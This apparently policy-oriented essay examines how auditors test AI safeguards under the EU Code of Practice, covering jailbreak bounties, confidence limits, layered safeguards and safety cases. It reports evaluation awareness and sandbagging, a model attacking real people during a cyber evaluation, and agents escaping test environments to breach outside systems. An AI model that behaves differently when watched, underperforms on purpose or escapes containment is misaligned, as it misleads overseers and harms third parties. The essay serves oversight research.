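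In a **penetration test**, specialists try to break in. To test a sandbox or permission system, they should control the model's actions directly, as in *Bounded Agents*. To test protection against theft, they can try to copy a dummy file the same size as the weights, which also tests output limits and alerts.

The result should state how much effort the testers made. The Code's outside attacker is comparable to ten professionals working for several months. If that means three months, the attacker has 30 person-months, while two testers working for two weeks provide about one. A clean result from such a short test is weak evidence that the company meets its Security Goal. The auditor can partly make up for this by giving the testers a head start, such as an ordinary employee's account, and seeing how far they get.

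## What auditors need in order to check a claim

For most checks on safeguards, an auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards, weeks of working time, and permission to publish the results, none of which a public chat window provides. The Code of Practice is more specific about these conditions than about how strong a safeguard must be. With all three, an auditor can show that a safeguard is weak, or that a stated amount of skilled effort failed to break it, but can rarely prove that it is strong.

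### What the Code obliges developers to provide

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards under attack, including by jailbreaking and fine-tuning. The breadth and depth of the testing must match how much the company relies on the safeguards, so a company whose model would be dangerous without its classifiers must test them more thoroughly than a company whose model is too weak to be dangerous. Samwald and colleagues also ask for a judgement of how likely a safeguard is to become less effective, because attack methods improve after a test ends.

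Appendix 3.4 lists what the testers need.

| Resource | What the Code asks for | Use in testing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The version with the fewest safeguards and, as appropriate, the model's internal activity, raw word probabilities and written reasoning | Measuring how much harm the safeguards prevent |
| Information | The developer's standing instructions to the model, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate | Finding out whether the developer trained on the test |
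| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days suits most cases | Trying again after the first attacks fail |
| Computing power and staff | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | Running automated attacks |

Twenty business days is an example, not a minimum, and it includes preparation. A team that spends two weeks building its tests has only two weeks left to attack.

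Under Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators must run tests too, with the same resources, and the company may not store or analyse their prompts and results without permission. The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on sale before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and must have no known difference, including in its safeguards, that would materially raise the risk. A company's most capable new model should rarely qualify.

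The other exception applies when a company looks early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint one. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it chooses how much to allow.

Measure 3.5 requires outside testing to continue after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Similarly safe models are again exempt. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission, which helps keep a test usable for longer. They also may not sue evaluators or block their accounts for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules such as not seeking out users' confidential data and not threatening anyone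 with their findings. Signatories can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless publishing would do exceptional harm.

These protections appear to cover only the evaluators a company has accepted under its own published criteria. A researcher who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary account probably can't rely on them.

Measure 7.3 requires the company to give the AI Office a report on each model that describes every safeguard, how it meets Measure 5.1 and where it falls short. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have elicited the model's full capabilities. For each relevant evaluation, the company must also explain how it ran and scored the test and supply at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs.

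Five samples are too few to check a developer's scoring. Suppose 5% of the answers a developer scored as safe were actually harmful. A random sample of five would include no harmful answers 77% of the time (0.95^5). The AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can ask for more samples, and should do so for any evaluation on which a release decision depends.

### What a long run of failed attacks proves

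The Code does not set a sample size. Its glossary suggests "large enough sample sizes" and measures of statistical power, which is the chance that a test detects a problem of a given size. If a safeguard fails on 1% of requests, a test of 100 independent requests has a 37% chance of producing no failures, so its power is 63%.

When a test finds no failures at all, a simple formula limits how high the true rate could be. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

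(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Anthropic's bounty on its January 2026 classifiers drew 198,000 attempts, and none produced a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The formula puts the upper limit on the rate of such jailbreaks at 3/198,000, or about 0.0015% per attempt.

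That figure says little about how safe the system is from a determined attacker. Even taken at face value, it would give a program that makes 100,000 attempts up to a 78% chance of at least one success. And the attempts were surely not independent, since people tend to rework the same idea. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of attempts:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

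where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of one person's attempts. Suppose 200 people had made 990 attempts each, with a correlation of 0.5. The 198,000 attempts would then be worth about 400 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 0.75%, roughly 500 times higher. These inputs are invented, but they show how much the result depends on an assumption that nobody usually checks.

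Corrections of this kind do not account for an attacker who adapts. The formula describes a typical attempt, but an attacker learns from each refusal and searches for the attempt most likely to work. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak on attempt 150,000 can use it on every later request and share it with other people, so the success rate before the discovery does not predict the rate after it.

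It is more informative to count independent teams. If every team fails, the same calculation limits the share of similar teams that would succeed with the same time and access:

| Independent teams, all of which fail | 95% upper limit on the share of similar teams that would succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

If one team tries and fails to break a safeguard, this reveals little about how strong the safeguard is, however many prompts the team sent. Auditors need results from several teams, which should have different backgrounds and not share notes, because two groups that use the same tools may fail for the same reason.

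Expert hours are a second measure. If attackers found jailbreaks at a steady rate, *T* hours without success would imply that they need at least *T*/3 hours on average. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in the January 2026 bounty, so a jailbreak that answers all eight questions would take at least about 580 hours on average. But the rate isn't steady when attackers learn, and an average over everyone who joined a bounty can hide how fast the best specialist would be. A plain statement such as "five teams of two specialists each attacked the live system for 100 hours and failed" is more useful than any of these estimates, because an official can compare it with the attackers they have in mind.

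Large samples are still the right way to measure the burden on legitimate users, because these users don't search for ways to get blocked. If a classifier blocks none of 3,000 randomly chosen coding requests, an auditor can be 95% confident that it blocks fewer than 0.1% of such requests.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

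The model may consider whether it is being tested without acting differently. In its own audits, Anthropic tried to measure the effect on behavior by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, the evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. The objection is fair, because an auditor can't correct a test score for a bias of unknown size and direction.

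A cautious auditor could count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion that it was being tested. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of an alignment test, the usual upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is 0.3%. If it showed suspicion in 960 of those runs, only 40 count, and the limit rises to about 7%. Even that limit may be too low, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the 40 runs may differ from the rest in other ways.

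In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. They base this on their investigation of an incident in July in which Mythos 5, during one of the Institute's cyber evaluations, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

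How much evaluation awareness matters depends on whether a safeguard works through the model's own choices:

| Test | Effect of evaluation awareness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent deceives users or exceeds its instructions | Large | The model may behave better when it suspects a test |
| Whether the model refuses dangerous requests | Moderate | It may refuse more often in a test, though a successful jailbreak is still a real failure |
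| What the helpful-only model can do | Moderate | The model could underperform on purpose |
| Whether retraining brings back removed knowledge | Small | Training rewards the model for showing what it knows |
| How many harmful exchanges a text classifier catches | Very small | The classifier scores a fixed text, whatever the main model suspected |
| Whether sandboxes and permissions hold | None, if testers control the actions themselves | The model makes no choices in such a test |

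Probes are harder to place than text classifiers, because the main model's internal activity might differ when it suspects a test.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code already commits signatories to minimising the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, including by underperforming. One way is to base tests on real tasks and real traffic, so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. But the Institute doesn't expect the problem to go away without further work. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For the most dangerous uses, that is a reason to prefer safeguards an auditor can test without relying on the model's good behaviour.

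### A proposal for frontier AI audits

An evaluator usually tests the system that a company provides. An auditor in the fuller sense also checks whether the company's account of that system is true. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audits would cover whole companies as well as their products, including how each company uses models internally, protects the weights and makes safety decisions.

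The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers within about a year of the state of the art.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and requires less trust in the company's statements. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
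- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** take still less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

A safeguard test result is misleading if the tested version of the system differs from the one customers use. An auditor with access to the live system's settings might have resolved the configuration problem that kept the AI Security Institute from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

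Each audit finding would also state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically when those conditions change. The auditor would choose the tests and pass marks instead of just confirming the company's own. This would address the weakness in Measure 4.1, under which each signatory defines what risk is acceptable. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft audit report, but not influence its conclusions.

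Several members of the group work for organisations that test or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations might gain from a rule requiring audits, which is a reason for someone else to set the standards for auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

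### Who pays the auditor

If developers choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor may lose the next contract to a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for lenient auditors, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A regulator could, for example, collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself. Developers would still pay but could no longer reward leniency. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose auditors well.

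The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. It is unclear when a fee becomes dependence. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one developer would find it much harder to walk away than one that earns 2%. The AI Office has proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026). Experts from 19 organisations discussed the plan in July and suggested criteria for scoring financial independence. The Office says its views may still change.

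### Objections about secrecy and capacity

Developers can reasonably object that deep access puts secrets at risk. An auditor who holds a helpful-only model or a list of working jailbreaks is another target for thieves. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that access to a model's internals can create security risks. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, at the company's offices and under strict confidentiality terms. AI tools could summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. Boards and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or redacted version.

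Giving auditors confidential data seems workable, since METR's review of Anthropic already drew on such data. Even if the methods that broke a safeguard stay secret, the public summary can report how many teams tried, for how long, with what access, and how many succeeded.

Auditors' limited capacity is the more serious objection. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, and that computing costs were rising.

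As a rough estimate, if eight developers each release four models a year, and one team spends 20 business days on each of the Code's four specified risks for every model, the work would take 2,560 team-days a year, or about 12 teams working full time. This looks achievable, given that the AI Office selected 20 organisations for its July workshop. Using ten independent teams for every risk would require about 116 teams and would still leave an upper limit of 26%. That is out of reach for now because few people have the necessary skills in both biology and attacking AI models.

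The sensible compromise is to use one team for most tests and several for the few safeguards that protect the public from a dangerous capability. Appendix 3.3 supports this, because it ties the depth of testing to how much the company relies on a safeguard. The shortage of evaluators also makes the exception for companies that can't find one more important, because companies could truthfully claim it more often. The AI Office could limit use of the exception by publishing a list of available, qualified evaluators and expecting companies to approach them.

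### What the EU can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Access to models is probably the most useful of these powers for judging safeguards, because the Commission's AI Office could have its own experts repeat a company's tests.

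The Commission has begun by questioning providers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly judged the documents insufficient.

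Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The investigations would concern the incidents last summer in which the companies' models got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson, who said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

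The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that they could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Code supports the Commission's side of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and it commits them to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law that it helps companies follow, so it is still unclear whether the exemption applies once a test harms someone outside the company. If it does, the Act would do little to regulate how developers contain their most capable unreleased models. Claims about a released model's resistance to jailbreaks would be largely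 unaffected, because the duty to report on the model's safeguards applies when the company puts it on the market.

As far as is known, the AI Office has not decided whether any company's safeguards satisfy Measure 5.1. The reported investigations may not lead to such a decision, because they concern agents that escaped from tests, not users who got past a classifier or a refusal.

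## Combining safeguards into one requirement

Tests of safeguards give results in different units, such as hours of expert attack, percentages of blocked requests and days needed to replace a banned account. Before releasing a model, someone has to combine these results into one judgement. A safety case does this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already have to write safety cases, which must show that a product stays within a risk limit set by the regulator.

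### The example safety case

Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote a safety case for a hypothetical hosted assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They argue that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm. The evidence comes together in four steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need.
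2. Paid attackers try to get these requests answered. Each attacker's result is a curve showing how many answers they had after a given time.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Real bans would interrupt the test, so attackers are only told when the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.
4. An "uplift model" converts the total time into expected harm.

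Bans therefore count as time the attacker loses. Faster bans help only if they make the attacker lose more accounts per answer, and they barely help if replacement accounts are easy to get.

Let *a* be the expected number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The expected yearly damage is

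*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards delay success. Suppose an attacker can use *Q* answers a day and needs *E*(*r*) extra days to get *r* answers past the safeguards. Then

*p*(with safeguards) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(without safeguards) at time *r*/*Q*.

The attacker can still reach the same chance of success, but it takes longer, and many people give up before then. The assistant's contribution to risk is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

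In this invented example, 100 people a year make a serious attempt, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. Anyone who gets 40 answers has a 10% chance of success, and nobody succeeds with fewer. Without safeguards, getting 40 answers takes 20 days, at two a day. The safeguards add 100 days, 30 of them because of bans.

| Situation | Days needed | Share of people who persist | Expected damage per year |
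|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 60% | $6.0 billion |
| Safeguards as tested | 120 | 5% | $0.5 billion |
| Twice as many attempts | 120 | 5% | $1.0 billion |
| Instant replacement of banned accounts | 90 | 9% | $0.9 billion |
| Universal jailbreak that cuts the added time to 10 days | 30 | 40% | $4.0 billion |

If the developer's limit is $0.75 billion, any of the last three changes would push the estimate over it. A developer that monitored only its safeguards would miss the doubling of attempts, because attempts can double without anyone finding a new weakness.

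Clymer and colleagues want the developer to keep testing after release, and to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast risk exceeds the limit. In their sample simulation, the risk crossed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because a novice needs a long time to use the answers. A month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause serious harm within days, and they leave that case unresolved. They also assume that a published jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt misuse, which seems optimistic.

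The uplift model was presented as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose a qualitative risk limit, arguing that tying test results to a numerical one suggests a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. This objection applies most strongly to the dollar figures. When a developer compares two sets of safeguards, the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out, so "the safeguards cut the risk by about 92%" is a safer conclusion than "the remaining risk is $0.5 billion". Even the percentage depends on a guess about how long people would keep trying.

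A developer can also argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards, or that society has become better at withstanding misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents both as alternatives to this kind of safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a plan to rely on the first argument until a model has dangerous capabilities, and then on one based on safeguards.

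### How this fits Measure 4.1

Measure 4.1 of the Code of Practice requires risk tiers based on what a model can do, while the safety case produces an estimate of harm. Clymer and colleagues connect the two by treating a model in a dangerous tier as acceptable if, with its safeguards, it poses no more risk than a lower-tier model without safeguards. A signatory could use this rule as its acceptance criterion and the safety case as the justification that the Code requires.

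The safety margin has to allow for safeguards that fail, capabilities that improve after the test, and tests that underestimate the model. In the example, a doubling of attempts more than uses up the seemingly reasonable margin between $0.5 billion and $0.75 billion. A margin would be easier to check if the developer assumed that its strongest safeguard had failed completely, then showed that the risk would stay below the limit until the safeguard was repaired. The simulation did something similar, with three months available for a repair that needed one.

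Measure 7.2 requires signatories to tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their justification. The last three rows of the table are such conditions. If one of them occurs, Measure 7.6 calls for an updated report, and companies must normally update the report on their most capable models every six months anyway. Unlike an aircraft maker, the company itself sets the limit on acceptable risk. If the risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 commits the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

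### What a second layer adds

Developers often justify layers of safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. If the same attacks defeat both layers, 5% get through and the second layer adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers facing the same inputs:

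share that passes both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 5% of attacks and the correlation is 0.43, about 2.3% of attacks pass both, nine times the rate for independent layers.

The error from assuming independence grows with the number of layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai also make a theoretical comparison of seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many of them share ways of failing.

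A correlation of 0.43 is realistic for AI models that check an agent's actions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports this as the median for pairs of such "judges", tested on 560 actions that a safeguard should block. That median counts referrals to a human as misses, whereas the table counts them as blocks.

| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Actual joint miss rate |
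|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed text rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Using a second judge from another company did not solve the problem, since a DeepSeek model tended to miss the same actions as the others. This could get worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

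The text rules added more because they work differently, but they missed 53% of the actions in a cloud-computing set they weren't written for. Nobody adapted the attacks to the layers, and an attacker who knew the rules could word an action to avoid them all. Yang found no detectable correlation between the rules and judges, but that doesn't prove they fail independently.

### Switching layers off one at a time

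An auditor can test for shared failures by attacking a copy of the full system, then repeating the same attacks with each layer switched off in turn. With two layers, switching off either one measures the other's miss rate. If both rates are 5%, the auditor should expect two or three of 1,000 attacks to pass the full system if the failures are independent, and about 50 if both layers miss the same attacks.

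With more layers, switching one off may change nothing, either because it is useless or because another layer catches the same attacks. The auditor can tell which by also testing each layer alone, since a useless layer will stop almost no attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this kind of test on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, weakly protected model from 2023. Attacks succeeded for 74% of harmful requests with no safeguards, 2% with all seven, and 57% with one classifier removed, so most of the protection depended on that classifier.

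Testing the six remaining layers separately would have led the developer to underestimate both successful attacks and refusals of harmless prompts. Separate tests predicted that 47% of attacks on the full system would succeed, but 57% did. They also predicted that the system would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. Some layers changed the model's instructions or altered the prompt, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone. Newer systems may behave better, but an auditor would still have to test the assembled system to find out.

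The attackers should adapt to each configuration, because replaying old prompts may miss attacks that work only when a layer is off. The auditor should also attack the unprotected model more than once, because some requests are easier to get answered than others, which makes failures coincide even if the layers have nothing in common. In the Vicuna-7B tests, two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. A shared failure is dangerous whatever causes it, but a developer needs to know the cause to decide whether replacing a layer would help.

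### Three model requirements

These requirements are illustrations, and a regulator would have to justify its own numbers.

| | Hosted chat model | Open-weight model | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected behaviour | Specific help with a biological weapon | Specific help with a biological weapon | Leaking private data, destroying data or expanding its own permissions |
| Attacker | A science graduate with ordinary accounts, eight weeks and $10,000 | A skilled team with the weights, specialist data and $1 million for computing | A stranger whose text the agent reads, or the agent itself |
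| Safeguards that count | Refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and bans | Only those built into the weights, such as data filtering | A sandbox, permission checks and monitors, all on by default and at least one of them not an AI model |
| Tests | Five specialist teams attack the full system for 100 hours each, then more briefly with each layer off | An outside team removes the refusals and trains the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks | Testers submit 1,000 forbidden actions directly, then repeat this with each layer off |
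| Pass mark | No team gets useful answers to more than 5 of 100 unseen requests, or more than 20 with any one layer off; the system refuses at most 2% of harmless requests | The most dangerous version completes at most 15% of a secret set of tasks, where 25% marks the danger tier | No forbidden action runs, and at most 10 run with any one layer off; the agent completes at least 80% of the ordinary tasks it could do without safeguards |
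| Retest trigger | Six months, a change to the model or safeguards, or a reported universal jailbreak | Any new release of weights, or a much better fine-tuning method | A new tool or permission, a new model version, or a serious incident |
| Phrase it satisfies | "Robust" | "Stronger than guardrails", if that means no dangerous capability to unlock | "Secure by default" |

The hosted requirement gives attackers hours instead of a single try at each request. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) found that allowing ten attempts raised attack success by 8 to 40 percentage points over a fixed benchmark. The best defence, which combined layers, still failed for 45.0% of harmful behaviours on one model and 11.7% on another. A pass mark therefore means very little unless it specifies the number of attempts or hours.

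The limit of 20 answers with one layer off is a safety margin in the sense of Measure 4.1. A system that depends almost entirely on one classifier, like the one around Vicuna-7B, would fail, however well it performed with every layer on. The limit also gives developers some protection while they repair a broken layer. It does penalize a developer with one excellent classifier for a failure that hasn't happened, but the Code explicitly calls on signatories to allow for such failures.

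A weak open-weight model could meet the requirement with no safeguards, but combining safeguards can still help a more capable model. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to data filtering made models more resistant to attacks on their internal activity. Under the requirement, developers get credit only for a lower score after the attack, not for combining safeguards.

After a retest, a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, but can use the results to inform the next release and warn defenders. Goemans and colleagues similarly say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight. The ten points between the pass mark and the danger tier are meant to cover later improvements in fine-tuning, but nobody knows whether ten is enough.

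The requirement that the agent have one layer that isn't an AI model follows from Yang's results, as does the need to define a blocked action. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, and five of the study's conclusions changed depending on whether referrals counted as blocks. A sensible rule would count a referral as a block only if the action waits for the human's answer.

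The developer should also log the exact model version used for every check. In the same study, a supplier used a different version from the one requested for 50 of 112 batches of requests to one judge. In 36 of those batches, the change was visible only in the version log. Without such a log, an agent's safeguards could change after the test and not trigger a retest.

### What standards bodies and industry have produced

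Existing standards and industry efforts cover parts of these requirements. ETSI's European standard for AI cybersecurity covers areas such as permissions and logging, but doesn't set a maximum jailbreak success rate. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy sorts biological safeguards without recommending a combination, and the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates a bypass only after someone has found it. NIST's Apostol Vassilev has proved that guardrails can't stop every adversarial prompt, which is a reason not to demand a zero failure rate from a chat model.

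The Code (Samwald et al.) says that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. A company must report how far its measures for protecting model weights follow relevant standards or guidance, such as a RAND report on securing them. The Code names no comparable document for safeguards against misuse.

The Code's signatories also discuss implementation in a taskforce. One meeting considered combining companies' forecasts of when models will reach higher capability levels, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information could improve estimates of how many people try to misuse a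 model, which are among the weakest numbers in a safety case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code may shape expectations outside Europe, so a pass mark agreed by its signatories could have influence there too.

### Should a rule require methods or outcomes?

The main objection to detailed rules is that they can lock in bad methods. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocks text a language model considers improbable. It stopped every prompt from one kind of automated attack and none of the 100 prompts from another. A law that required this filter because of the first result would force developers to run a safeguard that attackers can easily avoid. Early results for unlearning and tamper-resistant training also looked much better than later ones.

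The alternative is to require only an outcome, such as "no unacceptable risk of catastrophe", and leave everything else to the developer. This lets developers improve their methods, but regulators can't observe the outcome in time. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a safeguard works, since there might have been none anyway, and after a catastrophe it is too late to find out that the safeguard doesn't work. The developer would instead have to predict the outcome with something like an uplift model, and could choose favourable assumptions.

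A regulator can avoid most of both problems by specifying the attacker, the test and the pass mark but letting developers choose the method. Tests can also become outdated, so each requirement needs a retest trigger. Under Measure 7.6, a major improvement in evaluation methods may already be a reason to update a model report. The regulator would still have to revise the test occasionally, and developers would reasonably want notice before a new version applied to them.

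Prescriptive rules make more sense where an auditor can inspect the result directly. For example, checking that a safeguard is on by default or that the system logs model versions doesn't require simulating an attack. Such rules are also unlikely to stop developers from inventing better classifiers.

The Code's rules for protecting weights combine the two approaches by listing measures and letting a company replace any of them with an equivalent one. The agent requirement should have a similar exception, because the rule that one layer must not be an AI model could become outdated. A developer should be allowed to use two AI monitors instead if it can show that they rarely miss the same actions, including when attackers adapt to both.
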